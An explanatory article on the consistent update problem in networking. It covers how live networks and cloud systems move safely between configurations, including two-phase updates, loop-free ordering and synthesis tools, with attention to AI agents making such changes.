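# Guaranteeing safe transitions when AI agents reconfigure live networks and cloud systems

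## How live infrastructure is changed, and why a correct change can fail midway

Computer networks and cloud services run around the clock, so operators have to reroute traffic around devices that need repair, tighten firewalls, add servers and upgrade software while the systems are running. Networking researchers study how to move a running system from one working configuration to another without breaking it on the way, which they call the consistent update problem. A configuration is the complete set of rules and settings that determines how a system handles requests or packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Even when the old and new configurations are both correct, the service can fail during the change because the parts of a large system never change at the same instant. The problem is older than AI, but it has become more pressing since operators began to let agents make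 such changes. An agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and executes operational steps through software tools.

### How operators and agents make a change

A network's data plane consists of the switches and routers that handle each packet according to the rules installed on them. Its control plane decides those rules and distributes them. In a traditional network, the routers share the work of the control plane. They exchange messages about which links exist and what weight the operator has given each link, and every router computes its own shortest paths. To move traffic, an operator changes a weight and waits for the routers to pass the update along. Foerster, Schmid and Vissicchio (2018) point out in *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* that the routing protocols do not guarantee when, or in what order, the routers will receive it.

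A software-defined network (SDN) moves these decisions into a controller, which is logically one program even if it runs on several machines. The controller gives each switch a list of rules, each pairing a pattern with an action, such as "forward anything addressed to d to switch v1". This gives a programmer direct control over every switch, but the switches cannot react by themselves, so the controller must update the rules whenever a link failure or traffic surge affects them. Foerster and colleagues expect updates to be more frequent and more critical in such networks than in traditional ones.

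A company that rents machines from a cloud provider can change them by clicking through a web portal, typing commands, calling a software library, or writing infrastructure-as-code, a file that declares what should exist (three virtual machines behind a firewall, say). *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) explains that all four routes end in calls to the same provider interface. With the declarative file, a tool such as Terraform works out which calls will move the infrastructure from its current state to the declared one. Some systems do this continuously. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's safeguards for network operations, describes automation that constantly compares the actual state of the company's network with a model of its intended state and starts operations wherever the two differ. This is usually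 called reconciliation.

An operator who declares the end state doesn't have to think about the steps needed to reach it, but the tool still has to carry them out. For example, changing a Microsoft Azure virtual machine from the "standard" type to the cheaper, interruptible "spot" type takes a one-line edit to a Terraform file. Terraform makes this change by destroying the machine and then creating another, so for a while neither machine exists.

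Agents use these same interfaces. Early language-model tools for operations summarised events and helped to write queries. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, describe the move from these tools to agents that plan several steps, call command-line tools and alter configurations directly. They order such systems from a read-only assistant, through systems that draft a change, to a closed-loop controller that repeatedly submits changes and verifies the results. They also observe that deploying a good new configuration without temporary violations is harder than finding it.

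The interface determines whether the agent or the tool orders the steps. An agent that edits a Terraform file leaves the order to Terraform. To replace a machine from the command line, an agent has to save an image of it, destroy it and build a new one from the image. Early prototypes by Yang and colleagues failed at this sequence. While such an agent works out its next command, the system stays in the half-changed state left by the last one.

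### A firewall change that fails in both obvious orders

In *Abstractions for Network Update*, Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012) give an example small enough to check by hand. All traffic enters a network at one ingress switch, I. Three filtering switches, F1, F2 and F3, sit between I and the rest of the Internet. Traffic comes from two untrusted groups of hosts, Unknown and Guest, and two trusted groups, Student and Faculty. The security policy is that untrusted hosts may not use SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, and that all other traffic passes unmodified. The policy must hold at all times.

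At first F1 alone filters the untrusted traffic. Then the load shifts, F1 needs help, and the operator decides to bring in F2.

| Switch | Old configuration | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unknown and Guest to F1, Student to F2, Faculty to F3 | Unknown to F1, Guest to F2, Student and Faculty to F3 |
| F1 | Block SSH, allow the rest | No change |
| F2 | Allow everything | Block SSH, allow the rest |
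| F3 | Allow everything | No change |

Both configurations enforce the policy. Only switch I and F2 differ between them, so there seem to be two possible orders for the update. If the operator changes F2 first, switch I is still sending student traffic there, and F2 drops the students' SSH packets, which the policy says must pass. If the operator changes switch I first, guest traffic goes to F2 while F2 still allows everything, so SSH packets from guests get through.

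An order that works has four steps:

1. Switch I starts sending Student traffic to F3 and leaves the other groups where they are.
2. The operator waits until F2 has processed the packets already on their way to it.
3. F2 starts blocking SSH.
4. Switch I starts sending Guest traffic to F2.

This sequence is safe because step 1 moves every group off F2 before its rule changes. The new rule can't harm anyone while F2 is unused, and guests are sent there only once the rule is in place. The setting of I between steps 1 and 4 belongs to neither the old nor the new configuration, so someone had to devise it, since reordering the two original changes could not have produced it.

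The wait in step 2 is easy to leave out, but without it, a student's SSH packet that left I just before step 1 could reach F2 just after step 3 and be lost. This could happen even though the switches' combined rules never, at any moment, sent students to a filter that blocks SSH. Changing every switch at the same instant would not help, because packets already in transit would have been forwarded under the old rules at I and would then be filtered under the new ones at F2.

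Some changes have no safe order. *Consistent Updates for Software-Defined Networks* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a variant with only two filters, whose roles the operator wants to swap. Untrusted traffic cannot move to the second filter until that filter blocks the forbidden packets, and the second filter cannot start blocking until the trusted traffic has left it. The trusted traffic can only go to the first filter, which cannot stop blocking until the untrusted traffic has left. Unless the ingress switch can temporarily do the filtering itself, no ordering of these steps is safe. A two-phase update solves this by stamping each packet with the version of the rules that should handle it.

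### The safety condition

The firewall change involved two devices. If each of n devices has either its old or its new settings, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, including the all-old and all-new configurations. Ten devices have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. A transient state is any mixture of old and new settings that exists during a change.

If the devices update one at a time, a single run of the change visits only n + 1 of these combinations. Nobody can predict which ones, because instructions take different times to arrive and switches apply them at different speeds, depending on their hardware, data structures and load. A controller that sends all n instructions together therefore has to account for every combination. Counting individual rules gives even more combinations, because controllers install and remove rules one by one. A successful rehearsal proves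 little, since the same commands can produce a different sequence of combinations next time.

The requirement can be put formally. Let cₜ record the settings of every device at time t, and let qₜ record the packets then in the network, together with the path each has taken so far. The state of the network is the pair xₜ = (cₜ, qₜ); the formal model of Reitblatt and colleagues has the same two ingredients. Let φ₁, …, φₘ be the invariants, the properties that must hold at every moment, such as "no packet loops" or "no guest uses SSH". The change starts at time 0 and ends at time T. A check of the new configuration alone establishes that x_T satisfies the invariants. Safety during the change requires more:

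xₜ satisfies φ₁, φ₂, …, φₘ for every t from 0 to T.

Since the operator does not control the timing, a plan guarantees the condition only if the condition holds in every state the timing could produce. The plan must also finish, because otherwise doing nothing would satisfy the requirement.

The definition includes the packets, qₜ, because step 2 of the firewall plan depends on them. Without qₜ, the plan would look safe even if it skipped the wait. Some invariants require the state to include more, such as the volume of traffic on each link. The operator decides how strict the list of invariants should be. Foerster and colleagues note that a security-critical network may need very strong guarantees even if they greatly reduce performance, while elsewhere a short inconsistency may be tolerable as long as, say, no packets loop.

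### What goes wrong in between

Most of the literature concerns five kinds of transient failure. The loop and overload examples below come from the survey by Foerster and colleagues, and the load-balancer example from the 2011 paper by Reitblatt and colleagues.

| Failure | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Packets circulate and never arrive | Traffic used to run from v2 to v3 and will run from v3 to v2; v3 changes first, and the two send packets back and forth |
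| Black hole | A device has no rule for a packet and loses it | A switch deletes its old rule for a destination before the new one arrives |
| Policy bypass | Traffic avoids a check it must undergo | Guest SSH packets pass through F2 before F2 filters them |
| Overload | A link receives more traffic than it can carry | An operator steers all traffic onto a link with room for half of it, before closing the route that link leads to |
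| Broken connection | Packets of one conversation reach different servers | A load balancer reassigns some addresses from server A to a new server C, and a connection already open at A arrives at C |

One can detect a loop, a black hole or a bypass by following a single packet. But overload depends on the total traffic on a link, and detecting a broken connection requires comparing several packets. A guarantee about how the network treats each packet therefore does not rule out overload or broken connections.

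Overload can be a major cause of outages. In slides on Alibaba's wide-area network, Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) attribute 90% of its outages from misconfiguration to violations of traffic load. That figure covers only the outages that remained after Alibaba had spent more than three years running tools that check whether traffic can reach its destination, which had prevented most reachability errors.

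In production, a transient state can cause damage far from the device being changed. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016), a study of failures in Google's networks, describes one case. Engineers were moving a bundle of links from one border switch to another, and for a time the routing information still described the old layout although the link configuration had changed. The mismatch triggered a software bug that listed several blocks of addresses as originating in more than one cluster of servers. Another program, written on the assumption that each block has a single origin, treated the whole wide-area network as failed. It shifted the traffic of several metropolitan areas onto Google's other wide-area network, which overloaded and dropped packets.

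Reconciliation adds a further hazard, because the description of the intended state also passes through transient states. In an incident that Liu and colleagues report, a planning error assigned new machine racks to the wrong datacenter. A workflow that should have added new switches instead began changing the recorded location of existing ones, by deleting their entries from the model and then adding them back. Between those two steps, another workflow compared the model with the network, found switches that the model no longer listed, and decommissioned a large number of them while they carried live traffic. Monitoring detected no packet loss, because the probes that would have measured it ran on machines under the same switches and went offline with them.

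A mixture of old and new settings can also outlast the change. In another of Google's incidents, a workflow altered settings for both the controller and the switches, and a later, unrelated workflow pushed the new settings to the controller only. The switches fell back to a cruder way of dividing traffic among links. Nobody noticed until the mismatch had spread to enough of the network to cause congestion.

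### How often changes cause outages

Govindan and colleagues examined all 103 post-mortem reports that Google wrote on network failures over two years. In nearly 70 of the failures, a management operation was in progress on the network element that failed, though they note that the operation was not always to blame. Some overlap is expected because these operations are so common at Google. According to Liu and colleagues, an average Google cluster network undergoes a hardware repair every 35 minutes and a controller software upgrade every two weeks. The reports also cover only new kinds of failure, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely an operation is to fail.

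In the later Google study, Liu and colleagues find that management operations caused at least 58% of outages in the company's cluster networks since 2018. Neither study separates failures in a transient state from failures in which the new configuration was wrong, and a better transition method would prevent only the first kind.

*SkyNet* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors in modifying the network made up 16.7% of the root causes of Alibaba's network failures, compared with 42.6% for faulty device hardware. Alibaba Cloud's customer documentation, however, states that more than half of all major production failures originate from changes. These figures are compatible because the documentation counts major failures across all production systems and defines a change much more broadly, as any operation on a live system that may affect production services. Hardware faults are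 also common in a network with so many devices, but spare devices and links can absorb much of their effect. The share of failures caused by changes therefore depends heavily on which failures are counted, and Google's 58% should not be applied to other operators.

*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 175,000 changes that the Dutch bank ING made to its production systems between November 2022 and October 2023. About 2.4% of them caused an incident in the top two of the bank's five priority levels, which amounts to around 4,000 harmful changes in a year, or eleven a day. The count relies on incident tickets that named the change responsible, so it misses changes that nobody identified as the cause. An agent that made changes ten times as often, with the same failure rate, would make ten times as many harmful ones.

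## Updates in which every packet sees a single configuration

No order of updates can safely swap the roles of two filters if each filter holds only one set of rules. Suppose the ingress switch I sends untrusted traffic to filter F1, which blocks SSH, and trusted traffic to F2, which allows everything. A two-phase update lets each filter hold both sets of rules during the swap. It tags every packet with a version number, and each rule applies only to packets with the matching number.

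### How a two-phase update works

The version number takes up a few bits of the packet header that serve no other purpose. Kinetic, the prototype that Reitblatt and colleagues built, uses a field that normally identifies virtual networks. Before the swap, I stamps every packet with 1, and the filters' rules apply only to packets stamped 1. The controller then makes the change in four steps:

1. It adds the new rules to F1 and F2, for packets stamped 2, and keeps the old rules. No packet carries a 2 yet, so traffic flows as before.
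2. Once both filters have the new rules, it tells I to stamp packets with 2 and send them along the new routes.
3. It waits until every packet stamped 1 has left the network.
4. It deletes the old rules.

Between steps 1 and 4, the filters hold both sets of rules:

| Filter | Packets stamped 1 | Packets stamped 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Block SSH, allow the rest | Allow everything |
| F2 | Allow everything | Block SSH, allow the rest |

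A guest's SSH packet that leaves I just before step 2 carries a 1 and goes to F1, which blocks it. One that leaves just after step 2 carries a 2 and goes to F2, which also blocks it. A student's SSH packet gets through in both cases.

A larger network has many ingress switches, which can change one after another because each packet enters the network once and receives one stamp that every later switch on its path follows. The last switch removes the stamp, as Katta, Rexford and Walker (2013) explain in *Incremental Consistent Updates*.

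### The preservation theorem

Two-phase updates provide per-packet consistency, meaning either the old or the new configuration handles each packet from beginning to end. Reitblatt and colleagues proved that such an update preserves every property of individual packet paths that both configurations satisfy. For example, if neither configuration lets a packet loop, no packet loops during the change. Policies such as "guests cannot use SSH" and "web traffic passes through the firewall" also hold during the change if both configurations enforce them.

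The theorem concerns traces. A trace lists the places a packet has visited and what its header contained at each. A trace property is a set P of permitted traces, and a configuration satisfies P if it can produce only traces in P. Write T(C₁) and T(C₂) for the traces that the old and new configurations can produce on their own, and T(u) for those that can arise during the update. Ignoring the version stamps, per-packet consistency means that

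T(u) ⊆ T(C₁) ∪ T(C₂).

If both T(C₁) and T(C₂) lie inside P, then so does T(u), which proves the theorem. The only condition on P is that it must not depend on the stamps. The converse also holds, because T(C₁) ∪ T(C₂) is itself a trace property that both configurations satisfy. An update that preserves all such properties must preserve this one, so the update is per-packet consistent.

In a two-phase update, step 1 doesn't change any packet's path, because no packet matches the new rules yet. In step 2, each packet meets the changed ingress rules only once, so it sees them either before or after the change. Reitblatt and colleagues prove that following a step of the first kind with one of the second gives a per-packet consistent update, and they checked their main theorems in Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs. However, their formal definition of a two-phase update ends with the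 change at the ingress, so the proof doesn't cover deleting the old rules. That is safe only after a long enough wait.

Because of the theorem, an operator making a two-phase update of n switches has to check only the old and new configurations, instead of all 2ⁿ combinations of old and new switch settings. This saves time, since a single check with the verifier that Reitblatt and colleagues used took over an hour on networks with hundreds of switches. The operator also doesn't have to list in advance which properties the transition should preserve.

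The property has to hold in both configurations. If the old configuration has a security hole that the new one closes, packets stamped with the old configuration's number can still get through it.

### Keeping whole connections together

An update with per-packet consistency can still break a connection, since two packets of the same connection may carry different stamps. For example, when a load balancer reassigns some clients to a new server, a client halfway through a download must keep reaching the old one, because the new server has no record of the download.

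Per-flow consistency requires a single configuration to handle all the packets of a flow. Reitblatt and colleagues define a flow as a sequence of packets that have related headers, enter at the same port, and arrive no more than a set number of seconds apart. Their prototype installs the new ingress rules at a lower priority than the old ones and gives each old rule a timer. When no packet has matched an old rule for long enough, the switch deletes that rule and the new one takes over.

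The weakness of this method is that new connections can keep matching the old rule, which usually covers many clients and so may never expire. The controller can split the rule into narrower ones that expire sooner, but these take up more memory. In *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, Sukapuram and Barua instead have the ingress switch create an exact rule for each connection that is active during the changeover. New connections can then use the new configuration immediately, but the update cannot finish until the old connections end. Sukapuram and Barua advise operators to exclude very long-lived connections from such updates, because waiting for them could make the rest of the change useless.

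The Coq proof does not cover flows. Reitblatt and colleagues left the formal model of per-flow updates to future work.

### What the guarantee costs

Reitblatt and colleagues measured the overhead of per-packet updates on simulated networks of 48 switches and 192 hosts. During a full two-phase update, the switch with the largest overhead held 80% to 100% more rules than either configuration needed alone. When the application computed routes between all the hosts, each test required between 240,000 and 327,000 rule installations. They did not measure how long the updates took, because the simulator does not reproduce the timing of real equipment.

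The extra rules are a problem because fast switches store rules in TCAM, a type of memory that is expensive and uses a lot of power. A switch whose memory is more than half full may have no room for a second configuration. Installing rules can also be slow. In *Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates*, McClurg, Hojjat and colleagues (2014) cite times of around 10 milliseconds per rule on some switches. At that rate, replacing 1,000 rules on one switch would take about ten seconds.

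The wait in step 3 is usually short compared with the updates themselves. McClurg and colleagues note that a packet may cross a datacenter in microseconds, whereas updating one switch can take seconds. But the controller has to know the longest time a packet can spend in the network, and there may be no such limit. Mizrahi, Saat and Moses (2015), in *Timed Consistent Network Updates*, examined 20 sets of round-trip measurements from production networks. On average, the slowest one in 100,000 packets took at least 19 times as long as the mean, and in some networks the ratio was close to 100. If an operator waits for a fixed time, the guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, because a late packet may reach a switch after the controller has deleted the rules it needs.

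### Cheaper ways to get the same guarantee

The simplest way to install fewer rules is to update only what has changed. When a new host joins, for example, the controller can install rules for its paths inside the network first and at the ingress last, without giving the other rules a new version. A more general method in Kinetic replaces rules only along paths that differ between the two configurations. In the routing tests, this method reduced rule installations to between 39% and 59% of the number in a full update. It helped less with multicast, in which the network copies packets to a group of hosts, because a change to the group could alter almost every path.

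Katta and colleagues save memory by moving the traffic in rounds. Each round transfers some groups of packets to the new configuration and then deletes the old rules that no remaining group needs. Choosing the groups is difficult because several may share a rule, which must stay until they have all moved. On simulated networks of 24 switches, six well-chosen rounds reduced the extra memory from about 100% to under 10%. When the groups were chosen at random, the extra memory was still about 60% after two rounds and 20% after eight to ten. With the extra memory capped at 5%, three rounds could move 99% of the traffic, under the researchers' assumption that a few groups carried most of it. Moving the rest took up to ten more rounds.

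Another approach is to shorten the time for which both sets of rules exist. In an ordinary two-phase update, the controller waits for one step to finish before it sends the messages for the next. Mizrahi and colleagues instead send all the instructions in advance, with a time at which each switch should carry them out. They derive the worst-case duration of both methods:

- Without scheduled times: (N₁ + N₂ + N₃ − 3)Δ + max(Δ, D_c) + max(Δ, D_c + D_n) + D_c
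- With scheduled times: D_n + 3δ

N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the numbers of switches that install new rules, change the stamp and delete old rules, respectively. Δ is the longest gap between two messages from the controller, D_c the longest time a message takes to arrive and take effect, D_n the longest time a packet spends in the network, and δ the largest error in a switch's timing. With the delays they measured for their test network of 48 switches, the formulas give about 670 milliseconds without scheduling and 4 milliseconds with it. Most of the difference comes from their control software, which was slow to send messages, but even with no gap between messages the first formula gives about 15 milliseconds. Even with scheduling, the update must wait for old packets to leave the network, so D_n appears in both formulas.

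Timestamps can also replace the version number. *The Case for Data Plane Timestamping in SDN* (2016) proposes that ingress switches timestamp every packet, so that packets stamped before a chosen moment follow the old rules and later ones follow the new. *PPCU* (Sukapuram and Barua, 2016) uses timestamps to update only the switches whose rules change. Its threshold is the time at which the last affected switch installed its new rules. The first affected switch that a packet reaches compares the packet's timestamp with this threshold and records in the packet whether to use the old or new rules, and later switches follow that decision. Unlike the basic two-phase update, the method allows several updates at once if they affect different packets, but it requires programmable switches.

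Version numbers also help inside a single device. *Gryphon* (2025) describes cloud gateways whose forwarding rules are spread over several kinds of hardware that update at different speeds. When the fast hardware finds an entry with an old version number, it passes the packet to a slower path, which determines the current rule and installs it. This requires one comparison per packet, and the components don't have to update at the same time.

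An operator who needs only certain properties can often do without per-packet consistency. Foerster and colleagues describe FLIP, an algorithm that uses stamps only where ordering the changes carefully is not enough. In their example, FLIP needs one extra rule, while a full two-phase update needs four. However, computing a plan can take exponential time in the worst case.

### What the theorem leaves out

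A trace describes the path of one packet, so the theorem does not cover properties that depend on timing or on several packets. Reitblatt and colleagues give quality of service, congestion control and in-order delivery as examples. Even if both configurations keep every link within its capacity, a link can be overloaded while some traffic follows the old paths and some the new. Packets can also arrive out of order if the new path is faster than the old one.

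Time-sensitive networks reserve short transmission windows for data that must arrive on schedule. *Making Time-Sensitive Networking Deployable* (2026) points out that packets left over from the old configuration can occupy a window that the new one has assigned to another stream, making that stream's packets late even though every packet took a permitted path. Conflict-free update methods exist for scheduled traffic, but according to the paper, changing routes and several kinds of scheduling at the same time is still a challenge.

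The formal model also includes only packets and forwarding rules. A stateful firewall records which connections are opened through it. If an update moves an open connection to another firewall, the second firewall has no record of it and may drop its packets. Per-flow consistency avoids this by keeping open connections on their current firewall. Some devices also rewrite packet headers, which can interfere with the stamp the method depends on.

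The model also omits failures during the update. The stamp must not change until every switch has its new rules, but Sukapuram and Barua note that the original algorithm does not specify how the controller should confirm this or what it should do if a switch fails. If the controller goes ahead anyway, packets with the new stamp will reach a switch that has no rule for them.

In their improved version, each switch confirms receipt of the new rules, and the controller changes the stamp only after all have confirmed. If a confirmation is missing, the controller suspends the update and prompts the application to abandon or amend it. Abandoning it at this point is safe because all traffic still uses the old rules. Each ingress switch later reports when it changed the stamp, and the other switches keep the old rules until the last packet with the old stamp must have expired. This version takes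 six messages for every switch that both gains and loses rules. It handles crashes, broken links, lost messages and full rule tables, but not switches that behave unpredictably because of software bugs or an attack.

### Pinning a request to one software version

Cloud services have a similar problem when operators upgrade software. A user's request may pass through dozens of small programs, and during an upgrade some run the old version while others run the new. An operator can avoid this mixture by starting a complete copy of the new version beside the old one. The entry point sends each request to one of the copies, and programs call only others in the same copy. When the old copy has finished its last request, the operator shuts it down. The copies correspond to the two sets of rules in a two-phase update, and the choice at the entry point to the stamp.

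Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues (2023) propose that the platform handle this in *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications*. Developers write the application as if it were a single program, and the platform determines how to divide it among machines and deploys each version atomically. Grandl (2023) describes the parts as separate services that all run the same version of the code in slides about the resulting software, Service Weaver.

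The comparison with packets fails when requests store data. A packet in the formal model doesn't change any state in the switches, but a request often writes to a database that both versions share. Suppose the old version stores prices in dollars and the new one stores them in cents. A request pinned to the new version saves the price of a 20-dollar book as 2000, and a request pinned to the old version then charges a customer 2,000 dollars for it. The customer is overcharged even though pinning kept each request on a single version.

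Such mismatches are a common cause of failed upgrades. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 123 upgrade failures for *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*. Most happened because two versions of a system used incompatible data formats or interpreted the same data differently. About two-thirds affected all or most users, and testing before release had missed 63% of the bugs.

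*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for these bugs automatically. It generates test data on an old version of a storage system, upgrades the system and checks for errors. According to Chameleon, a research testbed that the team used, the tool found 15 previously unknown bugs in Cassandra, HDFS and HBase, which are all mature and widely used. Six of the bugs crashed the whole cluster and four lost or corrupted data.

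Preventing these failures requires versions that can read each other's data. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure Service Fabric, a platform for distributed applications, code that loads stored data during an upgrade may receive data from either an older or a newer version and generally has to handle both. Developers have to build in that compatibility before the upgrade starts, and no method of routing requests can add it later.

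### What an agent can leave to the library

In Kinetic, an operator can start a whole transition by calling `per_packet_update(config2)` with the complete new configuration, `config2`. Another call checks whether `config2` satisfies a stated policy. An agent with access to these calls could choose the target and leave the stamping, waiting and deletion to the library. The theorem doesn't depend on who chose the target, so the guarantee is the same for an agent as for an engineer. The agent's speed doesn't matter either, because the library never pauses halfway for the agent's next command.

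Bilal and colleagues similarly argue that agents should treat applying a change as a protocol rather than a single tool call. *NetAgentBench* (2026) shows what can happen when an agent simply sends commands to a router. The agent sets up a routing protocol by silencing all the router's interfaces and then reactivating the one it needs. This is harmless on a new router. But if the agent later reruns these commands to correct another setting, the working interface briefly goes silent, and the neighbouring router may drop the connection even though the final configuration is correct both times.

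An agent that manages traditional routers usually can't call a two-phase library. Foerster and colleagues note that a two-phase method exists for such networks but requires invasive changes to the routers' internal software. Even in a software-defined network, the guarantee holds only if all the agent's changes go through the library. An agent that can also write to switches directly could delete an old rule while packets that depend on it are still in the network.

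The library also installs a wrong configuration as reliably as a right one. If an agent leaves a firewall rule out of `config2`, every packet with the new stamp will pass through a network without that rule. The policy check will catch the mistake only if someone has written the requirement behind that rule into the policy.

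## Finding a safe order in which to change devices

A two-phase update needs spare rule memory and a stamp on every packet. An operator who can't provide these can have each device replace its old rules with the new ones, but then safety depends on the order in which the devices change. Changing them one at a time is slow, so planners usually divide the update into rounds. A round is a set of devices that can safely change in any order. The controller sends instructions to the whole set at once and starts the next round only when every device in the set has confirmed its change.

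The invariants must hold for every combination of updated and not-yet-updated devices in a round. Larger rounds make an update faster but allow more combinations, any of which could violate an invariant.

### Strong and relaxed loop freedom

Most of the theory about rounds concerns loops. Strong loop freedom forbids any loop in the network during the update, while relaxed loop freedom forbids only loops that a packet could reach from the source. Under the relaxed version, packets already in the network may get caught in a loop, but no new ones enter it. *Transiently Consistent SDN Updates* (Amiri, Ludwig and colleagues, 2016) describes the number of packets at risk as a small constant.

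The difference can be large. Suppose an operator wants to reverse the middle of a route from s to d:

- Old path: s, v1, v2, ..., vk, d
- New path: s, vk, ..., v2, v1, d

v1's new rule sends packets straight to d, so v1 can change at any time. But v2's new rule points to v1, and v1's old rule points to v2, so if v2 changes first, packets loop between them. Every neighbouring pair has the same problem, so each vi must wait for v(i−1). Strong loop freedom takes k rounds, one for each switch in the chain. The source s can change in any round, because no rule points to it.

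Relaxed loop freedom takes only three rounds:

1. s and v1 change. Packets from s arrive whichever changes first, since v1's new rule and vk's old rule both lead straight to d.
2. v2 to v(k−1) change in any order. Loops may form among them, but packets from s now go directly to vk and on to d, so they never meet these loops.
3. vk changes, which sends packets along the finished new path.

The strong version takes ten rounds for k = 10 and 100 rounds for k = 100, while the relaxed version takes three in both cases. With the relaxed version, however, a packet that had reached v5 before round 1 might bounce between v5 and v6 during round 2. The relaxed definition also protects only traffic from s, so packets that another host sends to d through v5 under the same rules can get stuck too.

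### How many rounds an update needs

For a single destination, a strongly loop-free order always exists. Amiri and colleagues note that the controller can change the switches one by one, working back from the destination, so that each switch changes only after its new next hop has changed. Packets cannot loop because they follow the old route until they arrive or reach a changed switch, and from a changed switch they follow the new route all the way to the destination. An update of n switches therefore never needs more than n rounds, though some updates, such as the reversed path, need almost that many.

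With relaxed loop freedom, long routes are much less of a problem. Foerster and colleagues report an algorithm for changing a single route whose number of rounds grows at most with the logarithm of n, so doubling the route's length adds only a fixed number of rounds. At the time of their 2018 survey, nobody knew whether a constant number of rounds would always be enough.

Finding the fewest rounds is much harder than finding a safe order. When an update replaces one path with another under strong loop freedom, a program can quickly determine whether two rounds are enough, but the same question for three rounds is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for solving every case would also provide fast methods for a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one.

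Amiri and colleagues proved that even the shortcut of changing as many switches as possible in each round is NP-hard, for both kinds of loop freedom. The first round is easy, since it consists of changing every switch whose new rule sends packets to a switch further along the old path. The problem can become hard in the second round, when the remaining old rules and the new ones form a branching tree.

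Choosing the largest possible round may also lead to more rounds overall. *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees* (Foerster, 2026) gives an example with four routers, at most two of which can safely change first. Changing routers 3 and 4 first lets routers 1 and 2 change together in the next round, but if routers 2 and 4 change first, routers 1 and 3 need a round each. In the worst cases in the 2018 survey, the greedy method needs a number of rounds proportional to n when a constant number would be enough, although it performed relatively well in simulations.

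Ordinary internet routing produces a tree for each destination, because every router has one next hop for it and routes merge on the way. Foerster's main result, from November 2026, is that deciding whether two rounds are enough to replace one such tree with another is NP-complete under strong loop freedom, even when a safe three-round plan is given.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. Changing a certain router in the first round represents choosing one of the alternatives. Foerster arranged the rules so that a loop forms in one of the rounds if choices contradict each other or a clause has nothing chosen. The network needs two rounds if the puzzle has a solution and three if it does not. Foerster used ChatGPT for some of the research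 and the formal proofs, and the proof checkers Lean, Coq and Isabelle confirmed the argument.

This means no known method can always find the shortest plan quickly, even when the only question is whether two rounds would be enough instead of three. This limit doesn't make safe updates harder to find, and an operator who has a safe three-round plan can use it.

### When no safe order exists

A safe order is no longer guaranteed to exist when one command changes a router's routes to several destinations. Suppose traffic to d1 currently goes from router A to router B and will be switched to go from B to A, while traffic to d2 makes the opposite change. Packets for d2 will loop between the two routers if A changes first, and packets for d1 will loop if B changes first. The operator can avoid this by changing the rules for each destination separately, if the routers allow it. Foerster and colleagues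 report that when routers switch to a new configuration one by one, even deciding whether a loop-free order exists is NP-complete.

Security requirements can also rule out every order. Let w be a firewall that all traffic must pass. The old path is s, a, w, b, d and the new path is s, b, w, a, d. Both pass through w, but whichever switch changes first, something goes wrong:

| First switch to change | Path of packets from s | Result |
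|---|---|---|
| s | s, b, d | Bypasses the firewall |
| a | s, a, d | Bypasses the firewall |
| w | s, a, w, a, ... | Loops |
| b | s, a, w, b, w, ... | Loops |

Putting several switches in one round doesn't help, because one of them will still take effect first.

Deciding whether an order can satisfy both requirements is NP-hard, according to Foerster and colleagues. They describe an algorithm, WayUp, that always keeps traffic passing through the firewall and finishes in four rounds, but it may create loops. An operator who cares more about security than about a short interruption could accept the loops. Otherwise the switches need extra rules, such as those of a two-phase update. The survey also describes simulations that used ordering alone to try to keep every packet on either its old or its new path. Ordering could rarely complete the whole update, but it could often change many of the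 switches, leaving fewer that needed version stamps.

### How a program searches for an order

Synthesis tools take the old configuration, the new one and a list of invariants, and search for a safe order. The tool by McClurg and colleagues expresses the invariants in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the packet does not reach d until it has visited w". In one of their examples, traffic crosses a small datacenter through core switch C1, and the operator wants to move it to C2 so that C1 can go down for maintenance. Only two switches have to change: A1, which chooses between the core switches, and C2, which has no rule for this traffic yet. The search works as follows:

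1. The tool checks that the old configuration satisfies the invariants.
2. It picks a switch that still has its old rules, say A1, and works out the configuration that would result from changing it.
3. If it has already examined this configuration, or has learned that it must be unsafe, it tries another switch.
4. Otherwise it runs a verifier. If an invariant fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is the path of a packet that breaks it. Here the packet passes A1 and is lost at C2. The tool then rules out every configuration in which A1 is new and C2 is old, whatever the settings of the other switches, and tries another switch.
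5. If the configuration passes, the tool adds the switch to the plan and repeats the process with the remaining ones. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.
6. When all the switches have their new rules, it inserts a wait between each change and the next, so that packets in transit can leave. It then removes the waits that it can show to be unnecessary.

In the example, this means updating C2 before A1. When McClurg and colleagues simulated the update without a planned order, the network lost every test packet for a time. The planned order kept the connection working throughout.

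Each counterexample also rules out some orders, in this case any in which A1 changes before C2. A separate program collects these constraints and stops the search if they contradict one another. McClurg and colleagues proved that any plan the tool returns is correct. They also proved that if there is a safe order in which each switch changes at most once, with a wait after each change, the tool will find one.

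The proof of completeness doesn't limit how long the search may take, but the search was fast in experiments. On simulated networks of up to 1,500 switches, where as many as 1,015 had to change, the longest search took 129 seconds on a desktop computer. Much of the speed comes from rechecking only the parts of the network that a change could affect. In the largest case, the tool removed all but two of 1,399 waits. The researchers also built cases in which no order of changing whole switches was safe, and the tool detected this within 154 seconds. It solved these cases by ordering changes to individual rules instead, which took up to 13 minutes.

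Most tools of this kind stop at the first safe order they find. *AllSynth* computes all safe orders and stores them compactly, so an operator could choose among them by another criterion, such as which order frees a faulty switch soonest.

### Networks whose routers react to one another

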